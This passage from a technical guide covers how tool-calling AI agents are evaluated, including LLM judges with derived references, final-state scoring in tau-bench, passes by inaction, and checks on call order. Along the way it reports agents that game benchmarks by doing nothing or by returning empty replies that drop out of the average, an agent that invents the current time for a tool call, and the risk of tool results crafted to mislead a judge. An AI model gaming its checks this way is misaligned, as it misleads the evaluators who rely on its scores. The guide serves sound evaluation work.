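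The derivation gap measures how much less often a judge accepts correct values on one of the other paths than correct values in view. Judges use very different parts of the scale. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B accepted 80 percent of correct arguments at a threshold of 0.002, while another judge needed 0.631. Ma and colleagues therefore set a threshold τ for each judge, benchmark and type of input, so that the judge accepts 80 percent of all correct arguments. If $A_\tau(p)$ is the share of correct values on path $p$ that it accepts, then

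$$\text{Gap}_\tau(p) = A_\tau(\text{visible}) - A_\tau(p).$$

On FC-RewardBench, Qwen3.8-27B wrongly rejected 13.4 percent of correct visible argument values and 49.5 percent of correct defaults.

The study used three benchmarks. From FC-RewardBench it took 630 requests whose wrong call has a wrong value. ComplexFuncBench, the set of travel tasks described in the previous section, supplied 347 correct calls and 644 wrong ones made by real models. FinTrace, a set of financial queries, supplied 2,334 correct calls, and the researchers made a wrong version of each by changing one argument by rule. Of the seven judges, five were LLMs. The other two, CLM and Jev, are scoring models that return a probability and no text. LangChain already offers Jev as a type of grader. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

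| Judge | FC-RewardBench: defaults | ComplexFuncBench: all values out of view | ComplexFuncBench: history-only | FinTrace: all values out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.93 | 30.76 | 66.63 | 25.95 |
| Jev | 20.26 | 22.67 | 59.39 | 27.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.26 | 34.71 | 76.81 | 23.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.40 | 33.30 | 74.87 | 24.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.03 | 25.99 | 57.08 | 29.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.00 | 23.95 | 55.97 | 23.31 |
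| Mistral-7B | 50.51 | 36.13 | 80.54 | 30.68 |

On the two multi-step benchmarks, the gap for all values out of view is between 22.67 and 36.13 points. Much of the gap on ComplexFuncBench is easy to explain, because a judge can hardly confirm a value from text it never received. The gap for default values on FC-RewardBench, between 14.40 and 50.51 points, is more surprising, because that benchmark has no earlier calls to cut and the judge could read the default in the parameter's description.

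On FC-RewardBench, 77 percent of default values were correct, compared with 75 percent of visible ones, so a judge has little reason to distrust defaults there. The case is less clear on FinTrace, where only 45 percent of values without a source were correct, compared with 97.5 percent of visible ones, so some of the judge's distrust may be sensible caution.

The gap matters more when a team grades whole calls, because one rejected argument can fail the call. Among correct ComplexFuncBench calls with some values in view and others out of view, the lowest-scoring argument was out of view in 70 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the judge, compared with about 49 percent expected by chance.

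### Hidden correct values and visible wrong ones

Ma and colleagues built a controlled test from 257 FC-RewardBench requests to see what judges do when the evidence is missing. In each request, they moved one value out of the user's text and into the result of an invented earlier call. The result lists eight entries, only one of which has the correct value, and the rewritten request identifies that entry by an attribute no other entry has. The correct entry comes second in one version, where the judge can see it, and last in the other, past the 1,000-character cut. A wrong entry comes first in both versions.

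The results are given as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. On the 0-to-100 scale used here, 100 means every correct value outscores every wrong one, 50 is chance, and anything below 50 means wrong values tend to score higher. For example, if two correct values score 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong values score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct value scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75.

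The four judges in this test had AUROCs between 91.89 and 99.88 when the correct entry was in view, and between 39.80 and 49.03 when it was hidden. When the hidden correct value was compared only with the wrong value still in view, AUROC was between 26.71 and 39.88. The judges therefore usually scored the visible wrong value higher, even though its entry lacked the attribute the user had asked for. A careful reader would have said that the right entry was missing, but the judges had only a yes-or-no scale. Anthropic advises letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information.

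Longer input helps with some of this. Three of the judges could read the full history. With it, their scores in the controlled test recovered to at least 98, and their gap on ComplexFuncBench for values found only in the history narrowed by between 37.5 and 62.8 points. For values with no source, the full history did not raise any judge's AUROC, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's by 13.8 points.

Searching the history for the proposed value and showing the judge the surrounding text can make a wrong value look supported. For example, if the customer once bought something else for 48 dollars, a search for 48 will seem to support a 48-dollar refund. Ma and colleagues tested this method on 59 wrong values that did occur somewhere in the history. At a threshold of 0.5, three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of them, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted only 2.

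### Deriving the expected value first

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DeRef (short for "derived reference"), supplies the missing reference call one argument at a time. Suppose a customer says that the lamp from order 4471 arrived broken and asks for her money back, but doesn't mention the price. `verify_identity` has returned her account record, which lists a 48-dollar desk fan near the top and the 84-dollar lamp after character 2,000. If a judge receives only the first 1,000 characters, its input includes the 48 but not the 84. Based on the controlled test, the judge might well mark Run A as a fail and Run C as a pass.

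DeRef would handle the amount as follows:

1. A separate model, the deriver, receives the customer's messages, all earlier calls with their complete results, and the schema of `process_refund`. It does not receive the proposed amount.
2. The prompt asks what the amount should be and where in the context it comes from. The deriver has to answer in at most three sentences, and it may answer that the context does not determine the value.
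3. The deriver might write: "The amount should be 84. The account record lists order 4471 as a lamp for 84 dollars, and the policy allows a full refund up to 100 dollars."
4. Software inserts this text into the judge's usual shortened input, after the conversation and before the function's description.
5. The judge scores the proposed amount. An amount of 84 agrees with the reference and 48 contradicts it.

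The researchers used Qwen3.8-27B as the deriver for every judge and did not retrain the judges. AUROC rose in all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark:

| Judge | FC-RewardBench | ComplexFuncBench | FinTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 72.5 → 89.6 | 63.4 → 85.6 | 83.4 → 89.1 |
| Jev | 90.8 → 93.3 | 75.0 → 88.7 | 89.1 → 93.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.8 → 89.5 | 66.8 → 83.1 | 85.2 → 92.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.0 → 93.4 | 78.9 → 95.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 |

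In the controlled test with the hidden source, all four judges scored between 98.40 and 99.59, which is no better than giving a judge the full history when it can read that much. The reference helped more on ComplexFuncBench. Qwen3.8-27B scored 90.3 when it read the full history and reasoned at length before judging, but 95.1 when it read the shortened input with a reference and answered at once. RevisEval, the strongest earlier method, shows the judge a revised version of the agent's own call. It came close to DeRef, which beat it significantly in eight of the twelve combinations. For Qwen3.8-27B, the two methods scored almost the same on FC-RewardBench and FinTrace.

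A judge with a high AUROC still makes errors at any particular threshold. At 0.5, Qwen3.8-27B with a derived reference accepted 8.6 percent of wrong values on ComplexFuncBench and 13 percent on FC-RewardBench. Correct history-only values also remained at a disadvantage of 26 to 38 points. The gap was smaller with the full history alone for the three judges that could read it, so a team that can handle the longer input may want to supply both the history and the derived reference. Qwen3.8-27B had its best result on ComplexFuncBench, 96.0, with both.

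### When the derived reference is wrong

If the deriver picks the desk fan's price by mistake, the judge will read the amount should be 48. Ma and colleagues simulated such errors by taking references that named the correct value and changing only that value to a wrong one. On ComplexFuncBench and FC-RewardBench, the judges then accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. AUROC dropped from at least 92 to between 43 and 78.

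In one case, a user asked for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon. The altered reference gave 15:00 as the expected value but still quoted "5 in the afternoon" as its source. All four judges accepted 15:00 and rejected 17:00. Such complete reversals were rare (14 of 749 arguments), but spotting this error required only knowledge of the 24-hour clock. Altered references misled the judges less on FinTrace, perhaps because its wrong values came from a mechanical rule and were easier to recognise. Even there, three of the four judges accepted far fewer correct values when given the altered references.

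Hiding the candidate keeps the deriver from simply endorsing it. When the deriver could see the candidate, it gave the agent's wrong value as the expected one for 6.6 percent of wrong arguments on ComplexFuncBench, compared with 1.1 percent when it could not. On FC-RewardBench the figures were 10.9 and 8.2 percent. In those 8.2 percent of cases, the deriver arrived at the agent's mistake on its own. This would probably happen more often if the same model served as agent and deriver, since it would tend to misread the same passages in both roles.

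The method also takes time. On one data-centre GPU, writing a reference took 2.4 to 7.3 seconds on average, while Qwen3.8-27B needed about a tenth of a second or less to judge a value with the reference in its input. The deriver writes a separate reference for each argument, so a refund with an order number, an amount and a currency needs three. That delay matters little for a nightly review of traces, but a customer would notice it if the check had to finish before each refund. A smaller deriver needs less compute but is less accurate. With Qwen3-8B as the deriver, the best judge's AUROC on ComplexFuncBench fell from 95.1 to 88.6.

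The experiments tested only LLM judges with 27 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the gap for the strongest current models is unknown. The reference also listed only one accepted value for each argument, which can lead the judge to reject another correct value. On FinTrace, DeRef did not shrink the gap for values without a source for three of the four judges.

Ma and colleagues recommend using DeRef to support human review. They would send high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that does not depend on the judge, partly because someone could write a tool result to mislead the deriver. The shop can already check the refund amount without the judge by comparing it with the price stored with order 4471. A derived reference is more useful for an argument like the reason for the return, which the shop cannot confirm from its database.

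## Checking the final state after the agent has acted

In final-state scoring, the evaluator lets the agent finish, then compares what the database contains with what it should contain. An agent can look up the refund policy once or three times, before or after the identity check, and still refund the correct $84. If the evaluator instead compared the agent's tool calls with reference calls, the test's author would have to anticipate these variations. Final-state scoring avoids most of that work. The best-known benchmark of this kind is τ-bench, a customer-service test that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024.

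### How τ-bench scores a run

Each task has a starting database, a policy for the agent, an instruction for a simulated customer and a list of reference actions. For the broken lamp, scoring would work like this:

1. The software loads a fresh copy of the shop's database.
2. A language model plays the customer. Its instruction might be: "The lamp from order 4471 arrived broken. You want your money back, and you are annoyed."
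3. The agent talks to the simulated customer and calls its tools, which change the copy.
4. When the conversation ends, the software loads another fresh copy and runs the reference actions on it, here a refund of 84 dollars and a confirmation email. This produces the expected database.
5. Code compares the two databases.
6. Code searches the agent's messages for any words that the task requires, such as "84".

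If $D_{\text{agent}}$ is the database the agent left behind, $D_{\text{ref}}$ the expected one and $W$ the set of required words, then

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{1}[D_{\text{agent}} = D_{\text{ref}}] \times \prod_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}[w \text{ occurs in the agent's messages}].$$

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not, so one failed check fails the run. The database comparison is just as strict because it uses a hash, a short code computed from the database's contents that changes if any value changes.

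Replaying the actions saves the author from writing out the expected database by hand, and it makes some software bugs cancel out. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, which documents the UK AI Security Institute's reimplementation of the benchmark, gives an example from the banking tasks. One tool files a report in a table that the original database lacks, so the report is lost without an error. Scores don't change, because the report is missing from both databases. But an agent that never files the report also ends up with the expected database, and only a separate check for the call would detect the omission.

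### Which runs pass

Suppose the shop's database records refunds and emails but not lookups or identity checks. Runs A to F are the ones from the earlier sections, and Run G is the split refund:

| Run | Final database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct | as expected | pass |
| B: identity verified late | as expected | pass |
| C: 48 dollars | refund of 48 dollars | **fail** |
| D: blames customer | as expected | pass |
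| E: policy looked up twice | as expected | pass |
| F: no confirmation email | email missing | **fail** |
| G: two refunds of 42 dollars | two refunds where one should be | **fail** |

Run E now passes, although an exact comparison of calls failed it for making a harmless second lookup. Run G, which split the refund, fails only because this database stores each payment separately. It would pass if the database stored one total per order.

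Run B is a false pass, because its final database is the same as Run A's. The shop could make `verify_identity` write an entry to the database, and the comparison would then catch an agent that never verified the customer. It would still pass Run B, because the entry would be in the final database despite being written late. Run D passes because the database holds no messages. A run in which the agent promises a 20-dollar voucher and never issues it would pass for the same reason.

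The method can also fail a run that served the customer well, because the expected database holds only the result the author foresaw. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task in a later version of the benchmark after using a loophole in the airline policy to get the customer a better result than the expected one. An airline might well agree that the run should fail, since it probably did not intend the loophole.

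Mistakes in calls that change data predict failure. *SABER* (2025) fitted a regression to τ-bench traces from three models. Each additional deviation in the number of such calls cut the odds of success by 55 to 92 percent on airline tasks and by 87 to 96 percent on retail tasks. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, which compares the agent's final database with the expected one, because only calls that change data can make the two differ.

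### Customers with tools, and the current release

In the original benchmark, only the agent could use tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools too. If a customer has no mobile data because their phone is in airplane mode, the agent can't turn airplane mode off itself and has to get the customer to do it. The customer's tool then changes the state of a simulated phone.

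A τ²-bench task can use any of five checks: the database comparison, the search for required words, conditions on the final state, a search of the trace for required calls, and plain-language statements about the conversation. Telecom tasks use only the conditions on the final state, for example that the phone's service is "connected". A program builds these tasks from small faults. Each fault has a function that causes it, one that repairs it and one that tests for the repair. The program checks that a task remains unsolved until every repair is made. It can generate 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

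Different implementations of the same benchmark can apply different checks. Inspect Evals has a model grade the ordinary-language goals of airline tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that these goals do not count towards the score of any task in the official software.

The current release is version 1.0.0, also known as τ³-bench, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026. Sierra's announcement, from the company that maintains the benchmark, lists a banking domain with 698 policy documents, a voice version and corrections to the older tasks. (The newest member of the family, τ^τ-bench from September 2026, tests something else: whether a coding agent can build a customer-service agent.)

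According to Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their grading or description. The faults include answer keys that require cancelling flights the policy forbids cancelling, and requests for dates already past, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Sierra credits many of the corrections to the tasks to an audit at Amazon.

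Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated a revised version into Japanese and found that about 10 percent of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid. In some, the customer's instruction doesn't say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent has to pick one and passes only if its choice happens to match the reference. In a small test on six airline tasks that they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 5 of 18 runs (27.8 percent) with the original English tasks and 14 of 18 (77.8 percent) with the repaired Japanese ones.

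A simulated customer can also ruin a run, and the final database alone would not show whose mistake it was. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 40 percent of retail conversations, and critical ones in 12 percent. For telecom, where the phone's state limits what the customer can do, the figures were 16 and 6 percent. In Yano and colleagues' Japanese retail tasks, GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 runs. An LLM judge attributed 23 of these failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the evaluation itself.

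### When doing nothing passes

In some tasks, the database should not change. For example, if a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket and the policy forbids it, the agent should refuse. The reference actions leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing produces the same final state.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such tasks made up 38 percent of the original airline set and 6 percent of the retail set. An agent that returned only empty replies passed all of them. It therefore scored 38 percent on the airline tasks, higher than the 35 percent scored by an agent running on GPT-4o. The empty agent would compare even better on pass^k because it passes the same tasks every time. Its pass^8 is also 38 percent, while the score of an agent that succeeds partly by luck falls as *k* rises.

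The search for required words has a similar weakness. In 2 percent of airline tasks and 3.6 percent of retail tasks, the required words were text copied from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the search can miss negation. For example, a search for "84" would match "I cannot refund the 84 dollars". It would also match "I have refunded 840 dollars", because "840" contains "84".

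Passes by inaction outlasted the 2025 warning. Zhang and colleagues tested 146 airline and banking tasks, which means a version recent enough to include the banking domain. For each task, they took the reference actions and derived runs whose correct verdict they knew. Leaving out a step or shifting one argument to a neighbouring value gave a near-miss, which should fail. Adding a harmless lookup gave an equivalent run, which should pass. They also included a run that did nothing. The official checks sorted the tasks into these groups:

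| Result of the official checks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reject inaction and every near-miss, accept the equivalent runs | 89 |
| Reject inaction but accept at least one near-miss | 33 |
| Reference changes nothing in the database | 24 |

All 24 tasks in the last row are airline tasks. In 23 of them, nearly half of the airline domain, there are also no required words, so an agent that does nothing earns full marks. In the 33 tasks of the middle row, the checks caught on average 53 percent of the near-misses. One likely reason is that some of the omitted steps were lookups, which don't change the database. But the checks rejected no equivalent runs in any task, so extra lookups were not penalized.

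Returning nothing can raise an agent's score in another way. Yano and colleagues found that the software treats empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure faults, retries them up to three times, and then leaves the run out of the average. The small model Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty replies and still scored 93.3 percent, because the average covered only the remaining runs. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, it scored 28.7 percent. Strong models rarely return empty replies, and their scores hardly changed.

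A shop can write its tasks to keep an agent from passing by doing nothing. If a refund is not due, the task can require the agent to look up the order and state the reason for the refusal. Anthropic also advises testing cases where an action should occur alongside cases where it shouldn't. For example, the shop could pair the 84-dollar lamp with a 140-dollar lamp, which exceeds the refund limit, to catch agents that refuse every refund as well as agents that grant every one. Before testing a real agent, the shop should run one that does nothing and add a check to any task it passes.

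### How often the verdicts match experts'

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared the official verdicts of four tool-calling benchmarks with those of experts. Three experts independently read the complete trace of each run, including changes to the environment, and then resolved their disagreements. The 496 tasks took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes each. In 92 of them, or 18.5 percent, the official verdict was wrong by the experts' standard:

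| Benchmark | Grader | Tasks | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | database comparison and checks on messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | syntax trees and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge, counting supported claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The last two benchmarks give agents tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. The tasks differ, so the table does not show whether code or judges are better. Each benchmark's error rate also comes from a single agent, Kimi-K2.6 for τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 for the other three. With 112 tasks, the true error rate for τ²-bench Retail could plausibly be between 6 and 17 percent.

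Code that compares whole states can fail an agent over a difference that doesn't matter. On 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, the official grader failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the final state did not match. Some of those agents had left out a required action, but others failed over a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request. The shop would have the same problem if its refund records had a free-text note, because "lamp broken" and "Lamp broken." would give different hashes.

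Of the 11 errors in τ²-bench Retail, eight were false fails and three were false passes. Because a capable agent has few bad runs, the three false passes can still be a larger share of the bad runs than the eight false fails are of the good ones.

In one false fail, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. (Vaghasiya and colleagues list the task under Retail, although flights belong to the airline domain.) Two reservations remained, at 402 and 306 dollars, and the agent correctly answered 708. It had made all five expected calls, and the database matched. The run failed because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling. Improving the word search would not have helped, because the expected answer was wrong.

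In one of the false passes, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the conversation to a human without calling the return tool, and the run passed. The comparison correctly found that the final database matched the expected one, since both were unchanged. If the returns were due, as the experts' verdict implies, the reference actions should have included them, and the run would then have failed.

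### Twenty-three runs of the same benchmark

An LLM judge may give different verdicts on the same final state, whereas a database comparison gives the same verdict each time. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran all 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9 percent (55 tasks) to 76.8 percent (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4 percent and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

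The benchmark's default scorer calls a language model twice for each task. The first call writes a list of key points that a good answer should cover, and the second judges the run against that list. Because the scorer generates a new list for each run, the same behaviour can be judged more strictly in one run than in another. If the first call fails, the scorer falls back on the steps that human annotators wrote. Its default judge is GPT-4.1-mini, which is weaker than the model recommended in the benchmark's paper.

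The agent also acted differently each time, and nobody knows how much of the 18.9-point range this caused, because the experiment repeated the agent's actions, the generation of key points and the judging together. To separate them, an evaluator would have to save one set of traces and score it repeatedly, first with a fixed list of key points and then with new ones. Any variation with the fixed list would come from the judge, and any additional variation with new lists would come from the lists. Any further variation in complete reruns would come from the agent.

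If every task had the same 69.4 percent chance of passing in each run, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the pass rate across runs would be about 4.7 points. It would be lower if some tasks were reliably easy and others reliably hard. The observed 5.4 points therefore suggests that verdicts on individual tasks were hardly stable, or that something affected many tasks in the same run. The range overstates the variation a little because it grows with the number of reruns. Two single runs would typically differ by about 6 points, which is still more than enough to change the order of neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

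### Checking the state first and judging second

Vaghasiya and colleagues' alternative, Tool-Veritas, gives code the first decision and lets an LLM judge score only what code can't. (It has no connection to Zhang and colleagues' *Veritas*.) Each task comes with conditions on the state of a sandbox, a closed copy of the environment, and the software tests them after every turn of the conversation. Each condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if not. If a turn has the conditions $g_1$ to $g_m$, the result of its state check is

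$$g_1 \times g_2 \times \dots \times g_m,$$

so a single failed condition makes it 0.

All the conditions must hold before the judge assesses qualities such as how clearly the agent confirmed the result, and the judge cannot overrule a failed condition. If a tool call produces an error, the agent may correct it within a limited repair window. The software records success on the first attempt separately from success after a repair.

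For the refund, the gates might require exactly one refund for order 4471, an amount of 84 dollars and a logged confirmation email. Run C would fail the second gate regardless of how politely the agent wrote. A punctuation mark in a note would no longer matter, because no gate checks the note. But a gate that checks only order 4471 would miss a second refund mistakenly issued for order 4417. Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes checks on both the parts of the state that should change and the parts that shouldn't.

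Testing after every turn can also catch some errors in the order of actions. Suppose a gate requires that no unverified customer has a refund. If the agent issues the refund in its first turn and verifies the customer in its second, the gate fails after the first turn. But if it makes both calls in one turn, the state afterwards is the same as in Run A, so the run passes.

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran six models on 70 tasks and compared the verdicts with those of experts. The two agreed on 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5 percent (Cohen's kappa of about 0.83). All 19 disagreements were false fails. The tasks and most of the models differ from those in the audit, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 90 percent agreement for τ²-bench Retail. The researchers present the 95.5 percent figure as evidence for the design, not as a ranking of benchmarks.

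The absence of false passes is also weaker evidence than it seems. The experts failed only 55 runs, and 29 of those came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model whose failures may be easy to spot. Even if the 55 runs were a random sample, the true false-pass rate could be as high as 5 percent. The judge also had almost no influence on the result, since 348 runs passed the gates and 346 passed overall. The 95.5 percent figure therefore measures the state checks, and a team can learn almost nothing from it about how well the judge scores communication.

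Someone still has to write the checks for each task. Zhang and colleagues had language models write them from the task description, without showing them a reference solution or an agent's run. On 58 τ²-bench tasks, their system's checks agreed with the official verdicts at a kappa of 0.79, counting a missing verdict as wrong. Checks written by seven general-purpose coding agents with the same underlying model ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. Across the benchmarks in the study, the generated checks erred mainly by rejecting correct runs.

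One of the system's rules is to rely on the database whenever both the database and the conversation bear on a requirement. In one task, a general-purpose agent wrote a check that accepted a run because a date of birth appeared in the conversation. The check that followed the rule rejected the run because the database had no record of identity verification.

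## Checking required steps and their order in code

To catch Run B's late identity check, a team has to look at the order of the calls. Let V stand for verifying the customer's identity, F for fetching the refund policy, P for paying the refund and S for sending the confirmation. Run A is V, F, P, S and Run B is F, P, V, S. Run E, which fetched the policy twice, is V, F, F, P, S. The simplest check compares each run with a reference sequence, here V, F, P, S.

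### Matching a reference sequence

Two open-source toolkits offer this comparison under different names. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, defines three match types. LangChain's *AgentEvals*, the guide to a package of the same name, defines four modes. Together they make five different rules:

| The run passes if it has | ADK | LangChain | Run B | Run E |
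|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same calls in the same order, with no extra calls | EXACT (default) | strict | **fail** | **fail** |
| all reference calls in order, perhaps with others in between | IN_ORDER | none | **fail** | pass |
| all reference calls in any order, perhaps with others | ANY_ORDER | superset | pass | pass |
| the same calls in any order, with no extra calls | none | unordered | pass | unclear |
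| no calls beyond those in the reference | none | subset | pass | unclear |

The unclear entries depend on whether a second policy lookup counts as an extra call, which the guide doesn't specify. ANY_ORDER allows extra calls, but "unordered" doesn't, despite the similar name. The shop would want Run B to fail and Run E to pass, and only IN_ORDER gives both results. A team using LangChain's package would have to write its own check to get them. An agent that does nothing passes in subset mode, as it does in some final-state checks.

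By default, LangChain's package treats two calls as equal only if their arguments are identical, so Run C's 48-dollar refund fails in every mode. A team can configure the package to ignore arguments, to accept a call with some arguments missing or added, or to use a custom comparison for one tool. The shop might relax the comparison for `send_confirmation`, whose wording varies, but relaxing it for every tool would let Run C pass. ADK's EXACT match type fails a run if any argument differs. The other two types look for the expected calls and presumably compare arguments in the same way.

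Moore (2026), in *Regression Tests for kagent Agents with agentevals*, read the package's code and found that the strict mode also checks the number of messages, who sent each one and which tool calls each contains. An agent that requests V and F in one message would therefore fail against a reference that has them in two. Moore found that the unordered mode compares only tool calls, although LangChain's *Agent Evals*, a newer guide, says that it requires the same message structure too. An example in the package's own guide passes in this mode despite a different structure. No mode compares the wording of replies, so Run D, which blames the customer, passes all of them.

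If the pass threshold is below 1, an agent can pass despite a serious failure. ADK gives each invocation (roughly, one user message and the agent's work on it) a score of 1 or 0, then averages the scores over the conversation. If the agent gets four invocations right and pays the wrong refund in the fifth, it scores 0.8 and passes at a threshold of 0.8.

### Partial credit for order

Some tools measure how close a run came to the reference by computing the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of calls that appear in both sequences in the same order, even if other calls come between them. For Run B, the LCS is F, P, S, which is three of the four calls.

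UiPath's *Tool Call Order Evaluator* divides the length of the LCS by the number of expected calls. Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators* also takes extra calls into account, with an F1 score based on the LCS:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{calls the agent made}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{calls expected}}.$$

For Run E, the LCS has four calls, so precision is 4/5 and recall is 4/4. The two tools give these scores:

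| Calls | What happened | UiPath | Pydantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, F, P, S | correct (Run A) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| V, F, F, P, S | policy looked up twice (Run E) | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| V, F, P | no confirmation email | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| F, V, P, S | policy looked up before identity check | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F, P, V, S | refund paid before identity check (Run B) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The runs in the last two rows get the same score because each has one call out of place, even though looking up the policy first is harmless and paying an unverified customer is not. Both tools also compare only the names of the calls, not their arguments.

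Evaluators should check such definitions before comparing scores across tools. Pydantic's LCS mode, `in_order`, gives Run B 0.75, while ADK's IN_ORDER gives it 0. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines precision as the share of the agent's calls that also appear in the reference. Taken literally, this definition gives Run E a precision of 1, because both of its policy lookups match a call in the reference. The software gets 0.8 only if it pairs each reference call with at most one of the agent's calls.

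The result also depends on what counts as a call. Pydantic leaves out calls that ended in an error unless the team asks for them. That makes sense for V, because an identity check that crashed hasn't verified anyone. But if an agent tries to pay first and the payment service returns an error, the sequence also leaves out that attempt, which the shop would probably want to know about.

### Several acceptable orders

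A single reference sequence fits even less well when agents vary their tool calls. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave a small model, Ministral 3 8B, written business procedures in its system prompt. The model produced 20 distinct sequences of tool calls per domain on average, and up to 44 for one procedure. Some of that variety is legitimate because the procedures have branches.

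A partial order states only the constraints that matter. For the refund, V and F must each come before P, and P must come before S. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four calls, only V, F, P, S and F, V, P, S meet all three constraints. Evaluators often draw a partial order as a directed acyclic graph, with an arrow from each step to any step that has to wait for it and no loops:

- V → P
- F → P
- P → S

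*MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs to score tasks that need several calls. In one task, the user asks for a chart of the stocks with the highest price increases on four markets. The agent can query the markets in any order or all at once, but it needs all four results before it can draw the chart. The score compares the graph of the agent's plan with the correct graph, and the last calls of each task have to match. The paper doesn't specify how the score treats earlier calls. If it compared only the last ones, Run B would pass, because its last call is the confirmation email, as in Run A.

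Their graphs follow the flow of data from one call to the next. The shop's rule is different because `process_refund` needs no output from `verify_identity` and will pay an unverified customer. A graph drawn from data alone would have no arrow from V to P, so the test author has to add that arrow based on the policy.

A graph also doesn't cover every valid way to complete a task. Fan and colleagues noticed that some models plan a journey with a single call containing two addresses, while others first convert them to coordinates. The final call has different arguments, but the traveller gets the same journey.

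### Milestones and minefields

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an Apple benchmark with 1,032 scenarios, lists events that must happen, called milestones, and events that must not, called minefields, rather than prescribing a route. A milestone can be a tool call or a change in the environment, and an agent can bring about that change by any route.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The four milestones are:

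1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database holds a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The agent in this example looks up the contact, tries to send the message and gets a connection error. It then turns on cellular service and sends the message. A check that requires the exact sequence of steps in the shortest route would fail this run because of the first attempt.

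The software compares every turn of the conversation with every milestone and gives each pair a similarity from 0 to 1. It then looks for the best assignment of milestones to turns that respects the graph. If $m_1$ to $m_n$ are the milestones and $f$ assigns each one to a turn, the milestone score is

$$\text{score}_{M+} = \max_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{similarity}\bigl(m_k, f(m_k)\bigr),$$

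where $f$ may only use orders that the graph permits. Both attempts to send the message resemble milestone 3, but the first came before cellular service was on. The software therefore assigns milestone 3 to the second attempt, and the failed attempt costs nothing. A computer can easily try every assignment in a case this small. With four milestones, two permitted orders and 14 turns, about the benchmark's average, there are 2,002 ways to give each milestone its own turn.

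The refund graph has the same shape as this one. If each correct call has a similarity of 1 and every other turn has a similarity of 0, then F, V, P, S scores 1, as the shop would want. Run B still scores 0.75. The graph requires the identity check to come before the refund, but Run B has them in the opposite order, so the software can count only one of them.

Minefields deal with events that deserve no partial credit:

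$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{score}_{M-} = 0],$$

where $\text{score}_{M-}$ measures how closely the run matches a minefield. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for tasks the agent can't complete. In one of them, the agent has a tool that calculates the difference between two times but no way to learn the current time, so any call to that tool must contain an invented value. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored 0.

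The shop could define a minefield as a database state in which an unverified customer has a refund. Run B would then score 0, if `verify_identity` writes its result to the database. Any similarity above 0 triggers a minefield, so the similarity measure has to return exactly 0 for harmless turns. That is easy for a database field but hard for text, because two unrelated messages usually share some words.

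### Rules as logic

Milestones belong to one scenario. The shop's identity rule applies to every refund, so it is more useful to write it as a statement about any trace. If $t_i$ is the *i*-th call, the most common kinds of rule are:

- *Precedence:* every refund has an earlier identity check.
$$\forall j\ \bigl(t_j = P \Rightarrow \exists i < j:\ t_i = V\bigr)$$
- *Absence:* a forbidden call X, such as a refund over 100 dollars, never happens.
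$$\forall i:\ t_i \neq X$$
- *Obligation after an event:* a confirmation follows every refund.
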